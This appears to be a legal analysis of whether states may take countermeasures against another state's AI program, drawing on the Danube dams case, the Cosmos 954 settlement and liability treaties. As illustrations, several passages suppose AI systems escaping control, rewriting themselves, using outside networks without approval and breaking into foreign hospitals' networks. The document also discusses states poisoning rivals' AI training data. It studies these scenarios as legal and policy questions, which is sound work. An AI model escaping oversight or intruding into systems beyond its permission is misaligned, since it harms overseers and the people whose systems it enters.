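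## Why an anticipated wrong does not permit countermeasures

Under international law, State B may not take countermeasures against State A before State A has broken a rule. This holds even if State B correctly predicts a breach and argues that it should not have to wait for a disaster before it responds.

### Nothing to stop and nothing to repair

Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows countermeasures only to induce a state to comply with its "obligations under Part Two". These are the duties that arise from a breach: to stop the wrongful act, repair the harm and sometimes promise not to do it again. A state that has not committed a breach owes none of these duties, so a countermeasure against it could not serve that purpose.

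The International Law Commission describes the aim of countermeasures as restoring "a condition of legality" between two states. Before any breach, that condition already exists, and State B's cyber operation would end it. The requirement of a prior breach is also older than the Articles. Before the 1930 conference at The Hague, every government that addressed the point said that reprisals, as countermeasures were then called, required a prior wrongful act.

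In most disputes, a state loses little by having to wait for a breach before it takes countermeasures. If State A has promised by treaty to suspend a training run on 1 June, and State B is sure in May that it will not, State B can protest, withdraw voluntary aid and prepare its response. If the run continues, State B can take countermeasures on 2 June. Waiting is dangerous only when the first breach might also be a catastrophe, which is what State B fears from AI.

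### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, navigation and flood control. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create a reservoir to feed a power plant at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia. A second Hungarian dam downstream, at Nagymaros, would even out the changes in water level. Hungary feared damage to wildlife, groundwater and the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water, so it suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned that dam in October.

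By then Czechoslovakia had invested heavily in the power plant, so it looked for a way to run it alone. An engineering firm described seven options in 1990, and only one, Variant C, needed no Hungarian cooperation. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia started building a new dam at Čunovo, where both banks of the river were in its territory. In late October 1992 its builders used barges and large stones to dam the river, diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal that led to the plant.

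Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's position, took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the court found both countries in breach.

Hungary had pleaded necessity. Its position resembled State B's because it had broken an obligation in order to prevent future damage that scientists could not yet measure. The court accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest but held that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable. Hungary's Academy of Sciences had said that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The court also thought that Hungary had other ways to protect Budapest's water, such as treating river water, even if they cost more.

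Hungary had also helped to create the situation, because it agreed to speed up the works three months before it suspended them. State B would have a similar problem if its own AI program were driving the race.

The court then considered building Variant C separately from using it. According to The Slovak Spectator's *The Hague duel* (1997), the judges held by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia was entitled to begin the works in November 1991. Until October 1992, it had worked only on its own territory and could have abandoned the works if the governments had reached an agreement. These were preparations, and a state does not commit a wrongful act merely by preparing for one, so Czechoslovakia committed no breach until it dammed the river.

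As a fallback, Slovakia argued that the diversion was a countermeasure against Hungary's breach. Applying the conditions for countermeasures, the court found that Czechoslovakia had responded to a previous wrongful act, directed its response at the state that had committed it, and asked Hungary many times to resume work. But the court also found that the effects of the diversion were not commensurate with the injury, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project whose benefits it would share.

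The court rejected the argument on proportionality, so it did not decide whether the diversion met the last condition, that a countermeasure must aim to bring about compliance and therefore be reversible. Czechoslovakia lost even though it was responding to a real breach after more than two years of complaints. State B's case would be weaker because there would be no breach to respond to.

### From the riverbed to the data center

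State A can use the Danube ruling to defend the early stages of its company's program. Building a data center resembles building the dam at Čunovo. The work takes place on State A's own territory, and the company can stop at any time or rent the machines to someone else. Training is usually preparation too, because a company can finish a model and never use it.

Deployment is only partly comparable to the diversion of the river, because the diversion took water from Hungary at once, while a company can deploy an AI system without harming anyone abroad. If State B relies on the no-harm rule and a breach requires harm, the equivalent of the diversion is the harm itself. Under a treaty that banned deployment or training, the breach would occur at that earlier stage.

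The court excused the early works because they did not "predetermine the final decision". The International Law Commission says that whether preparations do so depends on the facts and on the obligation, so State B's best reply is to argue that some training runs leave no later decision to make. For example, State A's company might arrange for a system to start rewriting itself and using outside networks as soon as it reaches a certain score, without anyone's approval.

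This argument is reasonable if the automatic step would itself break a rule. It is much weaker if State B fears that the system might escape during training, because even a likely escape may not be predetermined. State A can also preempt the argument by requiring a human decision before each new stage, provided that the decision-maker could actually refuse.

The distinction between preparation and breach also applies to State B, which may write malicious code on its own computers and train people to use it, just as Czechoslovakia was free to build its dam. Installing the code in State A's data center is different, because State B would then be acting inside another country's systems.

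### What governments say about preventive cyber operations

Austria said in 2024 that preventive cyber measures taken before a state has committed a wrongful act "cannot be justified under the law of state responsibility". Its examples were exploiting weaknesses in other states' networks and planting "logic bombs", code that lies dormant until something triggers it. The statement appears in *Countermeasures*, a collection of national positions kept by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

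That would be a serious obstacle for State B. To disable a data center quickly, it would probably need to gain access well before it knew whether State A would break a rule. On Austria's view, if gaining that access breaches an obligation to State A, State A's expected wrong does not excuse the breach.

Denmark took a more permissive position in 2023. It considered whether a state may respond to a cyber operation that its own defences have stopped, and said it cannot be presumed that a state must suffer actual harm first. The Czech Republic said in 2024 that a lack of physical damage does not rule out countermeasures. These statements help a victim whose attacker has failed or done no visible damage, but they do not help State B during training, when State A has not attacked anyone. Denmark also said that states may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act, and the Czech Republic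 required the act to be ongoing.

Governments have been more willing to relax the duty to give notice of countermeasures than the requirement that a wrong has already occurred. Costa Rica said in 2023 that a state need not meet the procedural conditions when doing so would defeat the purpose of the measure. In *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, a 2020 essay on American cyber strategy, Deeks reports that Britain denied any absolute duty to give notice, and that France and the Netherlands made exceptions for urgent cases. These statements concern how a victim may respond to a wrong and do not allow it to act before one occurs. Deeks knew of no state that had explicitly claimed a right to anticipatory countermeasures.

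Austria's statement does not make law by itself, and many governments have never addressed the question. But a state arguing that customary law now permits preventive countermeasures would need to show that governments have claimed that right, and the public statements on record tend to reject it.

### Acting on mistaken intelligence

A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about the breach. This risk is serious if State A's program is secret, because State B then has to rely on spies, satellite images and intercepted messages.

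According to CCDCOE, a state taking countermeasures must prove that the conditions for them are met. The standard of proof is unsettled, but international courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that the alleged facts are substantially more likely to be true than not. Canada said in 2022 that a state needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the accused state was responsible, and need not publish the kind of evidence a court would demand. Canada was describing what a state should know and disclose when it acts. It did not say that a mistaken countermeasure would be lawful, though State B might cite the statement to defend a reasonable mistake.

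State B's doubts also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that its analysts are 80% sure that the company is training the system they fear, 80% sure that State A's government knows, and 80% sure that the government has not supervised the work. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A case that seems strong at each step can therefore be little more likely than not to be right overall, which would fall well short of clear and convincing evidence.

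The third judgment is likely to be the hardest. Other states can detect a large training run from chip purchases and electricity use, but these show little about what a regulator has done. Suppose State B disables the data center and then learns that State A had inspectors inside the company all along, with the power to stop the run. State A had taken reasonable care and so had committed no breach, which makes State B the wrongdoer for disabling the data center.

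State B could also be wrong about the law, even if it has every fact right. It might assume that the no-harm rule covers AI, or that carelessness is a breach before any harm occurs, and a court might disagree. In the Danube case, both governments defended their conduct as lawful, and the court ruled against both.

State A should not benefit from secrecy. State B can ask for information, and a refusal may support an inference about what State A is hiding, much as Albania's control of its coast helped Britain prove its case in *Corfu Channel*. But if State B cannot establish a breach in time, it cannot rely on countermeasures. Discussing cyber operations in 2020, the Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, considered countermeasures unavailable if the United States could not establish, by the time it had to respond, that an act was wrongful and attributable to a state, according to Deeks.

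### The case for acting first

Cyber operations can be over within seconds, so a victim that waits for one to finish may have nothing left to protect. Deeks describes some commentators' proposal to let states disrupt illegal operations that are about to happen. She suspects governments are already unwilling to let an adversary complete a wrongful operation just so they can respond lawfully. She doesn't claim that existing law permits anticipatory countermeasures, but she wants the United States to say whether it thinks they are lawful, or should be, and on what conditions. She also warns that the target may see them as a plain violation of international law.

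The argument from speed applies poorly to AI. A frontier training run can take months, which gives State B time to protest, demand an assessment and apply lawful pressure. The commentators also have in mind an adversary that has decided to act illegally. If State A's company loses control of its system, nobody will have decided to harm State B, so State B would have to predict an accident.

State B might answer that it must act at the last safe moment, because events could move very fast once a system starts improving itself. But nobody knows when that moment is, so a cautious government would act well before it, when the evidence is weaker. Rival governments would also have reasons to choose different dates.

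A better argument for allowing countermeasures before a breach is that the harm could be irreversible. Countermeasures work by getting a wrongdoer to stop and make amends, which is useless if the first breach kills most of the people they were supposed to protect. The prior-breach rule has a real defect in such a case, because it would deny State B this excuse until the excuse was worthless.

But necessity, the plea that Hungary lost, can already excuse a state's response to grave danger, and it does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing. If State B's evidence meets the conditions for necessity, State B does not need an anticipatory countermeasure. Otherwise, it would be using a predicted breach to escape limits that apply even when a state predicts a disaster.

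The most appealing argument for allowing countermeasures against an anticipated wrong is the comparison with self-defence. If the law lets a state use force before an armed attack, it seems strange to forbid a mild cyber operation before a lesser wrong. Deeks says that states generally accept a right to act against an imminent armed attack, although this is more controversial than she suggests.

The two excuses treat anticipated wrongs differently partly because they have different purposes. Self-defence exists to repel an attack, and a state can sometimes do that only by moving first. Countermeasures enforce duties that arise after a breach. The gap in protection may also be smaller than it looks. Buchan argues in *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence* that self-defence justifies every measure necessary to repel an armed attack, including non-forcible ones. If he is right, a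 state that may use force against an imminent attack may also use a mild cyber operation against it.

Anticipatory countermeasures would then be left for wrongs less serious than an armed attack. A state can take countermeasures in response to a breach of almost any obligation, including a promise to lower a tariff, so allowing them in advance could let governments enforce rules against one another based on forecasts. Supporters could limit the right to cases of grave and irreversible harm, but the right would then be very close to the plea of necessity.

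If an expected wrong were enough to permit countermeasures, State A could use them against State B too. Under MAIM, State A has good reason to expect sabotage, which would be unlawful without an excuse, so it could disable State B's cyber units first. Each government would then have a legal argument for striking before the other did.

### Wrongs that come before the harm

Some conduct is unlawful before it hurts anyone, and State B can respond to it without predicting a future wrong. Threatening force is one example, so if State A issued an ultimatum threatening to attack with its AI system, State B could take non-forcible countermeasures to get the threat withdrawn. Other rules, such as those in the Genocide Convention, prohibit attempts and incitement. No comparable rule prohibits an attempt to build dangerous AI, though a treaty could include one.

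Refusing in advance to keep a promise is a harder case. In some countries, if a builder announces in March that he will not start work in June, the customer can end the contract and sue immediately. Lawyers call the builder's announcement an anticipatory breach. The International Law Commission found no apparent equivalent in international law, but it noted that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties counts an unjustified repudiation of a treaty as a material breach. A state can repudiate a treaty before it has to do what the treaty requires.

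Suppose State A and State B have agreed to cap the computing power used for training, and State A declares that it no longer considers itself bound. State B could plausibly treat the declaration as a breach without waiting for State A to exceed the cap. The Vienna Convention's remedy is to suspend or terminate the treaty, a poor choice here because it would free State A from the cap. Countermeasures would leave the cap in force while State B pressed State A to honour it. An intelligence report that State A secretly intends to cheat would not be enough, because State A would not have repudiated the treaty.

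A state that responds to a continuing breach is not anticipating a wrong. If State A has a duty to assess the training run and is still failing to do so, State B is responding to an existing breach. The same would be true if carelessness alone breached the no-harm rule. State B's forecast of a catastrophe may affect how serious the breach is, but any right to act comes from the breach itself.

If State A's breach has ended but may happen again, State A may owe a guarantee that it will not repeat the wrong, as well as reparation. Dias notes doubts about whether states may use countermeasures to obtain such guarantees, and says that, according to the International Law Commission, the answer depends on proportionality.

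Deeks, citing the law professor Michael Schmitt, takes a broader view of repeated wrongs. When a breach is part of a series, countermeasures may continue after that breach ends, to stop the series. She imagines Russian military intelligence corrupting the voter rolls of twenty North Carolina counties in 2016, continuing such attacks through 2018, and planning worse for 2020. The United States could take countermeasures before the 2020 election because Russia had already broken the law.

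State B could use this argument after several intrusions by the same company's AI agents, but it would need a series of breaches by State A. An intrusion that State A could not reasonably have prevented would not count.

### The West Point analysis of sabotage

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, ask whether the United States, in its AI race with China, could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They raise the question in a 2024 post about the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point.

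Corn and Jensen first ask whether China has committed a wrong. They find it extremely unlikely that China's AI development amounts to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defence. In most cases they don't consider it a prohibited intervention in American affairs either, though they say such an intervention "would perhaps open the door" to countermeasures. They are open to the idea that some sabotage is lawful, but they do not suggest that fear of China's future conduct could replace a breach.

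However, they test China's research only against the rules on force and intervention. They do not ask whether a government has breached a duty to prevent harm or to assess a dangerous project, so their conclusion leaves State B's main arguments open.

Corn and Jensen also argue that some sabotage needs no excuse because it breaks no rule. They find no rule that prohibits cyber sabotage as such, and think that corrupting data would rarely amount to a use of force. It could still be an unlawful intervention if it were coercive and interfered with matters that international law leaves to each state. In their view, whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome. One meant to dictate China's choices might be coercive, while a carefully designed one that merely slowed its progress might not be.

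This reasoning suits quiet competition better than it suits MAIM, which is meant to make a government give up its project. It also creates a dilemma for State B, which must normally tell State A what it has done wrong and demand that it comply before taking a countermeasure. If a court later finds that State A had broken no rule, that demand becomes evidence that State B was trying to dictate State A's choices. If State B keeps quiet to avoid looking coercive, it weakens any later claim that the operation was a countermeasure.

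The Lieber Institute post also does not discuss whether tampering with computers in another country violates that country's sovereignty even without coercion. Governments disagree about this, and *Corfu Channel* gives State A some support, since the court found that Britain's minesweeping violated Albania's sovereignty. If Corn and Jensen are right that some data poisoning is lawful, State A may also poison the data that State B uses to train its own systems.

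## When a state may owe compensation without having broken the law

Even if State A supervises its AI company carefully, the company's system might escape and do damage in State B. State A would probably not have breached the no-harm rule, which requires only reasonable care. But State B could fairly ask why its people should bear the losses from another country's experiment.

In some areas of law, whoever runs a dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody did anything wrong. In many countries, for example, a company that blasts rock near a village must pay for cracked walls even if the blasting was legal and the company handled the explosives properly.

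International lawyers usually call a state's duty to compensate for harm from lawful activity "liability", and keep "responsibility" for the consequences of a wrongful act. A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the harm, and may face countermeasures until it does. A state that is only liable must pay compensation but may continue the activity.

### How the International Law Commission split the subject

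In 1969 the Commission decided to leave the risks of lawful activities, such as space flight and nuclear power, out of its work on state responsibility. In 1978 it took them up as a separate topic called "international liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law", which Pellet describes as a "rather esoteric title" in *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. This work led to the Prevention Articles of 2001 and a set of principles on compensation in 2006.

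The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) assume that a government took reasonable care and that serious damage crossed the border anyway. Victims should then receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator of the activity and without having to prove fault. National law or a treaty may cap the amount. The principles are less demanding of states than an earlier draft, in which the Commission wrote that a state's activities might give rise to compensation "notwithstanding the continued characterization of the acts in question as lawful". The Commission reviewed the existing liability schemes and found that states had accepted liability of their own essentially only for space activities.

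The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to work out which of them reflected customary law. According to the United Nations General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), the Commission recommended turning the Prevention Articles into a treaty, but asked the Assembly only to endorse the principles.

If governments applied the principles to AI, State A's company would be the obvious operator. The International Law Commission defines an operator as anyone in command or control of the activity when the incident happens. The company should still count as the operator even if nobody controlled the system after it escaped, because the definition concerns control of the activity, and the Commission counts the power to manage or oversee the activity as control. In the same way, the owner of a burning refinery is still its operator. The definition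 works less well if thieves steal the model weights and run the system themselves, since the thieves would then be in control and would be unlikely to pay.

State B could also recover the reasonable costs of limiting the damage, such as isolating and rebuilding hospital networks. But as under the Prevention Articles, the damage would have to result from the activity's physical consequences.

### The satellite that fell on Canada

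Space is the exception because governments agreed to pay for accidents themselves. Under the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972), a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Launching states include those that launch the object, arrange the launch or provide the territory for it. A government therefore has to pay even if a private company launched the rocket from its territory.

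In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a uranium-fuelled nuclear reactor. It soon began to behave abnormally, and on 24 January 1978 it broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said the reactor's design ensured its complete destruction on re-entry and that there should be no sizeable hazard.

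Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were dangerous enough to kill, according to Canada's statement of claim, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The search lasted until October, with a break for the spring thaw, and cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which left out what it would have spent on its personnel and equipment in any case, as Schwartz and Berlin explain in *After the Fall* (1982).

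Canada relied first on the liability convention, arguing that radioactive debris had damaged property by making some Canadian land unfit for use. It also cited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that this treaty makes states liable for damage from space objects without expressly requiring fault or a wrongful act.

Canada added two arguments that did not depend on space treaties. It claimed that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for very risky activities, especially those involving nuclear energy, and that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty "by the mere fact of the trespass".

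The sovereignty argument could help State B most, because a violation of sovereignty is a wrongful act and would permit countermeasures. If a satellite violates sovereignty merely by falling on a country, an AI agent might do so by straying into a foreign server. But Schwartz and Berlin considered the claim for trespass alone "extremely weak". No international court had ruled on falling satellites, and both governments treated the crash as an accident. A newspaper had counted at least 45 earlier cases of space debris landing in other countries, yet Canada's was the first claim by one state against another for damage from a falling space object. Schwartz and Berlin also thought a claim for harmless trespass would be incompatible with the liability convention, which compensates only actual damage.

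After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed on 2 April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada claimed and roughly a fifth of what the search cost. The protocol, which the UN's space office reproduces in *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, describes the payment as a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration". It does not mention the convention, liability or any wrongdoing.

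Schwartz and Berlin still regard the settlement as an important precedent. It shows that a state may pay for a space accident without anyone establishing fault. It is much weaker evidence of a general rule, because the Soviet Union admitted nothing and had already joined a treaty that required it to pay. In its statement of claim, Canada also asked only for money and did not demand that the Soviet Union stop launching nuclear reactors.

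### Why nuclear operators pay instead of governments

The main treaties on nuclear power plants, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, instead make the plant's operator liable. Victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless or work out which supplier made the faulty part. In return, the operator's liability can be capped. The original Vienna Convention let a state set the cap as low as $5 million per accident.

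A cap on a nuclear operator's liability protects the industry but can leave victims of a large accident without full compensation. Later agreements, such as the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, therefore add public money once the operator's share runs out.

The following table compares these arrangements with ordinary state responsibility.

| | Who pays | What the victim must show | Limit on the amount |
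|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | A breach by the state, and damage that the breach caused | None; the state owes full reparation |
| Space convention | The launching state | Damage on the ground from its space object | None |
| Nuclear treaties | The plant's operator, sometimes with public funds on top | Damage from a nuclear accident at the plant | Usually a cap |
| Principles of 2006 (not binding) | Usually the operator | Significant cross-border damage from a hazardous activity | A cap is possible |

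An AI treaty could follow either model. Holding the state liable would suit State B better, because State A has more money than any company and could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. It would also give State A's government a financial reason to supervise the company. Governments that host AI companies would probably prefer the nuclear model for the same reasons.

### Is there a general rule of strict liability between states?

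No treaty makes states liable without fault for damage from AI, so State B would need a customary rule or a general principle of the kind Canada asserted. The case for one rests partly on fairness. Schwartz and Berlin point out that people in a single community may have to put up with some harm for the public good because they share an idea of what that good is. States share no such idea, so no state can be expected to sacrifice its people or territory to another's project without compensation. It seems reasonable that State A should pay for accidents caused by AI if it collects the profits.

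Practice since the Canadian claim gives little support to such a rule. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe, but no government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union, which had not joined the nuclear liability treaties.

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 supports the same conclusion. Some governments had asked the court to apply the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The court replied that states have put this principle into treaties for particular sectors and into national laws, mostly by making private companies strictly liable. It found no acceptance that the principle applies directly between states unless a treaty provides for it. But it left open the possibility that forms of strict liability for hazardous but lawful acts "are developing". A careful State A would therefore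 have a good defence today if State B demanded payment for an accident, though that defence may weaken over time.

### From an unpaid bill to a countermeasure

Suppose governments do adopt an AI treaty modelled on the space convention, and both State A and State B join it. A system that State A has supervised properly then escapes and wrecks equipment in State B's hospitals. State B would have to go through four steps before it could take countermeasures:

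1. State A owes compensation, because its territory hosted the system that did the damage. Its careful supervision is no defence.
2. The AI program remains lawful. State A does not have to stop it, so State B has no wrongful act to respond to yet.
3. The amount has to be settled. Under the space convention, a claims commission can decide it, but its decision binds the two states only if they have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. State A could therefore dispute the bill for some time before its refusal to pay clearly became a breach.
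4. If a binding decision sets the sum at $400 million and State A refuses to pay, State A breaches the treaty. State B may now take countermeasures to get its money.

The natural countermeasure would be for State B to withhold $400 million that it owes State A under another agreement until State A pays. Destroying the AI program would not serve the purpose of a countermeasure, because it would not bring State B any money, State B could not undo it, and State A never had a duty to close the program down.

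State B might instead take the data center offline until State A pays, since a countermeasure need not concern the obligation State A breached. But State B would have to explain why it could not simply withhold money, and the outage might cost far more than the debt.

State B would have even less basis for a countermeasure under a treaty modeled on the nuclear ones. The company would owe the compensation, and State A might only have to provide a fair legal procedure, such as letting foreign victims sue in its courts on the same terms as its own citizens. If the company then went bankrupt and could not pay, State A would not necessarily have breached any obligation.

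### Proposals for cross-border AI compensation

Lawyers have begun to ask how such a scheme might work for AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards, particularly when the victims live in another country. She cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised difficult questions about which country's courts should hear such a claim and which country's law should apply.

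Tran looks at how other fields compensate victims of harms such as vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. She identifies several elements that an AI scheme could borrow: strict liability, a single party who must pay, and funds that pool the risk. In fields such as nuclear power, governments sometimes also act as the reinsurer of last resort, paying when losses exceed what private insurers will cover.

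How well this would work depends on the kind of harm. Following the political scientist Louis Pauly, Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure, and insurers are already testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. An attack on critical infrastructure is harder to insure, because it can affect many countries at once and governments tend to put their own interests first in a crisis.

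Tran also raises an objection to public funding. Taxpayers help compensate people injured by vaccines because vaccination benefits everybody, but it is less obvious why they should pay for harm caused by a private AI company. One reply is that the government chose to allow the activity and collects taxes from it, though this is a better argument for charging State A's taxpayers than for charging taxpayers worldwide through an international fund.

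Tran does not propose a particular institution, because she thinks competition between the leading AI powers makes a binding agreement very difficult. She is probably right about a fund for catastrophes, but agreement looks more achievable for small accidents like the clinic incident. The sums would be modest, and a government that hosts AI companies might prefer a routine payment to a diplomatic dispute.

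### Should uninsurable activities be illegal?

No fund could compensate the victims of the worst outcomes. A payment can replace hospital equipment, but it is worth little to a country that has lost most of its population, and nobody would be left to collect it after human extinction. State B could argue that the law tolerates dangerous activities partly because somebody can compensate the victims, so an activity whose possible harm nobody could compensate should be unlawful in itself.

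This is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but existing law does not support it. In its commentary on the Prevention Articles, the International Law Commission explicitly includes "ultrahazardous" activities among those that international law does not prohibit. These are activities that rarely cause harm but would cause grave harm when they did, which is how many people describe advanced AI. The Commission leaves an affected state free to argue later that a particular activity is prohibited, but the state would have to find that prohibition elsewhere.

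The nuclear treaties also count against State B. Governments knew that a severe accident could cost more than any operator or insurer could pay, and they capped liability and provided public funds rather than treating nuclear power as illegal.

Insurability would be a poor test of whether building an AI system is lawful. An insurer may refuse to cover a system because it is extremely dangerous, or because it is new and there are no past accidents from which to calculate a premium. Under such a test, the same activity could become lawful when an insurer changed its mind or when a government agreed to cover the losses, even though that government might be unable to pay after the worst disasters.

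An insurer's refusal can still be useful evidence. If several insurers examine a system and decline to cover it because they think it might cause a catastrophe, State A has been warned, and a careful government would investigate.

Governments persuaded by the argument could write it into a treaty. They could agree, for instance, that nobody may begin a large training run without insurance or a state guarantee covering $50 billion in damage abroad. If State A let its company train without that cover, State A would be in breach as soon as training began, and State B could take countermeasures to make State A obtain the cover or suspend the run. But the requirement would not stop a company that could afford the premium, so it would do little to reduce the risk of extinction unless the treaty also restricted training.

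## Which states could respond when the risk threatens everyone

Suppose State A has broken a rule that covers its AI program, for instance by failing to supervise a dangerous training run. State B still needs its own right to respond. That right is easy to show when chemicals from State A poison a river in State B, but harder to show when an AI system might kill everyone on Earth, because nearly two hundred states then face the same threat and State A can ask why State B should be the one to switch off the data center.

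The right to take countermeasures ordinarily belongs to injured states. Other states may sometimes bring claims over the same breach, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether those states may also take countermeasures.

### Three ways to be an injured state

Under Article 42, State B is injured if State A owed the breached obligation to it individually. The simplest example is a treaty between two countries. In June 2023 the United States announced countermeasures against Russia for violating New START, a nuclear arms treaty. No other state was a party, so only the United States could claim to be injured. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), cite the announcement as an example of governments relying on the Commission's rules.

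A general duty can work the same way once the harm reaches a particular country. When copies of the AI system break into State B's clinics, State B is the victim. State B could also make itself the victim of a procedural breach by sending State A a documented request for information about the program. If State A ignores the request, it has failed to answer State B in particular.

Many other obligations are owed to a group of states, or to all states. A breach of one of these injures State B if it specially affects State B, meaning it affects that state "in a way which distinguishes it from the generality of other States". The Commission's example is pollution of the high seas. Every state has an interest in clean oceans, but the pollution specially affects a state whose beaches it reaches.

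Under Article 42, a breach can also injure every other member of the group at once, if it radically changes their position "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". Disarmament treaties are the standard example. Each party gives up its weapons because the others do, so if one secretly rearms, the rest can hardly be expected to go on disarming.

A treaty capping the computing power used to train AI would probably belong in this category. State B would then be injured as soon as State A's company exceeded the cap, without having to show that the breach affected it more than the other parties. Under Article 46, every other party could respond separately.

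The existing duty of care is not of this kind, because State B can still supervise its own AI companies when State A is negligent, and its duty to do so does not lapse. State B might argue that a government that supervises strictly will fall behind one that doesn't, but Article 42 refers to a state's position in performing the obligation, not its competitive position.

Governments can also specify in a treaty which states may bring a claim. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* use the Kiel Canal, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued under a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that allowed "any interested Power" to do so. According to the International Law Commission, the Permanent Court accepted all four claimants because each had ships, even if some could not show a financial loss. Only France sought and received compensation. A similar clause in an AI treaty would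 give every party access to a court, but the drafters would have to address countermeasures separately.

### Obligations owed to everyone

The idea that a state can have obligations to the whole world became prominent through Barcelona Traction, a case about a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain, saying that most of its shareholders were Belgian. In 1970 the ICJ dismissed the claim because the alleged wrong was to the company, so only Canada could have complained on its behalf.

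The ICJ contrasted Belgium's claim with obligations *erga omnes* (Latin for "toward all"), which a state owes to the international community as a whole. The court called these obligations "the concern of all States" and gave as examples the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

Under Article 48 of the ILC Articles, if State A breaches an obligation *erga omnes*, any other state may invoke its responsibility, which means making a formal claim. If the obligation is owed to a group of states and protects their collective interest, any other state in the group may do the same. The International Law Commission adds that these states do not have to act together, and that a state needs no special entitlement merely to protest.

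The Gambia used this kind of right when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Gambia, a West African country, had suffered no injury itself. In 2022 the ICJ let the case proceed because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention and every party to it has an interest in the others' compliance.

The climate opinion applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. In paragraphs 439 to 443 of the text published by the United Nations, the judges held that states' duties to protect the climate from emissions are obligations *erga omnes*, including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. States owe their duties under the climate treaties to all the parties. A state that has not been injured may therefore demand that the polluter stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make reparation to the victims, but it cannot claim reparation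 for itself.

Applied to AI, the rules give three possible positions:

| Position of State B | What it may claim from State A | May it take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|
| Injured (Article 42) | An end to the breach, guarantees, and reparation for itself | Yes, under the usual conditions |
| Not injured, but State A owed the obligation to everyone or to a group that includes State B (Article 48) | An end to the breach, guarantees, and reparation for the victims | Unsettled (Article 54) |
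| State A owed it nothing | Nothing, though it may protest | No |

The judges discussed claims, not countermeasures, in their paragraphs on obligations *erga omnes*, so State B cannot cite those paragraphs as permission for a cyber operation.

### Whether AI risk concerns every state in law

To use Article 48, State B must show that State A's duty over AI is owed to all states. State A has a good initial objection, because the ICJ based its conclusion on the states' common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". No state owns these, and everyone depends on them. But nearly all the servers, cables and hospitals that an escaped AI system might attack belong to someone and are in some state's territory.

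The most recent statement by international lawyers has the same limit. In August 2025 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and judges whose resolutions are influential but not binding, adopted a resolution titled *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Under Article 7, the duties to prevent environmental harm in these areas are obligations *erga omnes*, and any state may invoke another's responsibility for a breach and "take action in conformity with international law to ensure compliance".

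Much of the resolution would help State B if it covered AI. It defines risk to include a low probability of disaster, and it requires a state that discovers a risk to notify all other states. But Article 1 limits it to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Even an AI-assisted pandemic would largely fall outside it, because the victims would live in national territory. The preamble also refers to the "progressive development" of the rules, which conventionally means that some of the text may go beyond existing law.

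State B can reply that obligations *erga omnes* did not begin with the environment, since none of the examples in *Barcelona Traction* involves a commons. Every state has a legal interest in stopping genocide, even when a government commits it entirely within its own borders. It would be strange if that interest did not extend to preventing the destruction of all peoples. The climate opinion also begins its reasoning with the broader remark that rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may produce such obligations, and the survival of humanity is surely a common good.

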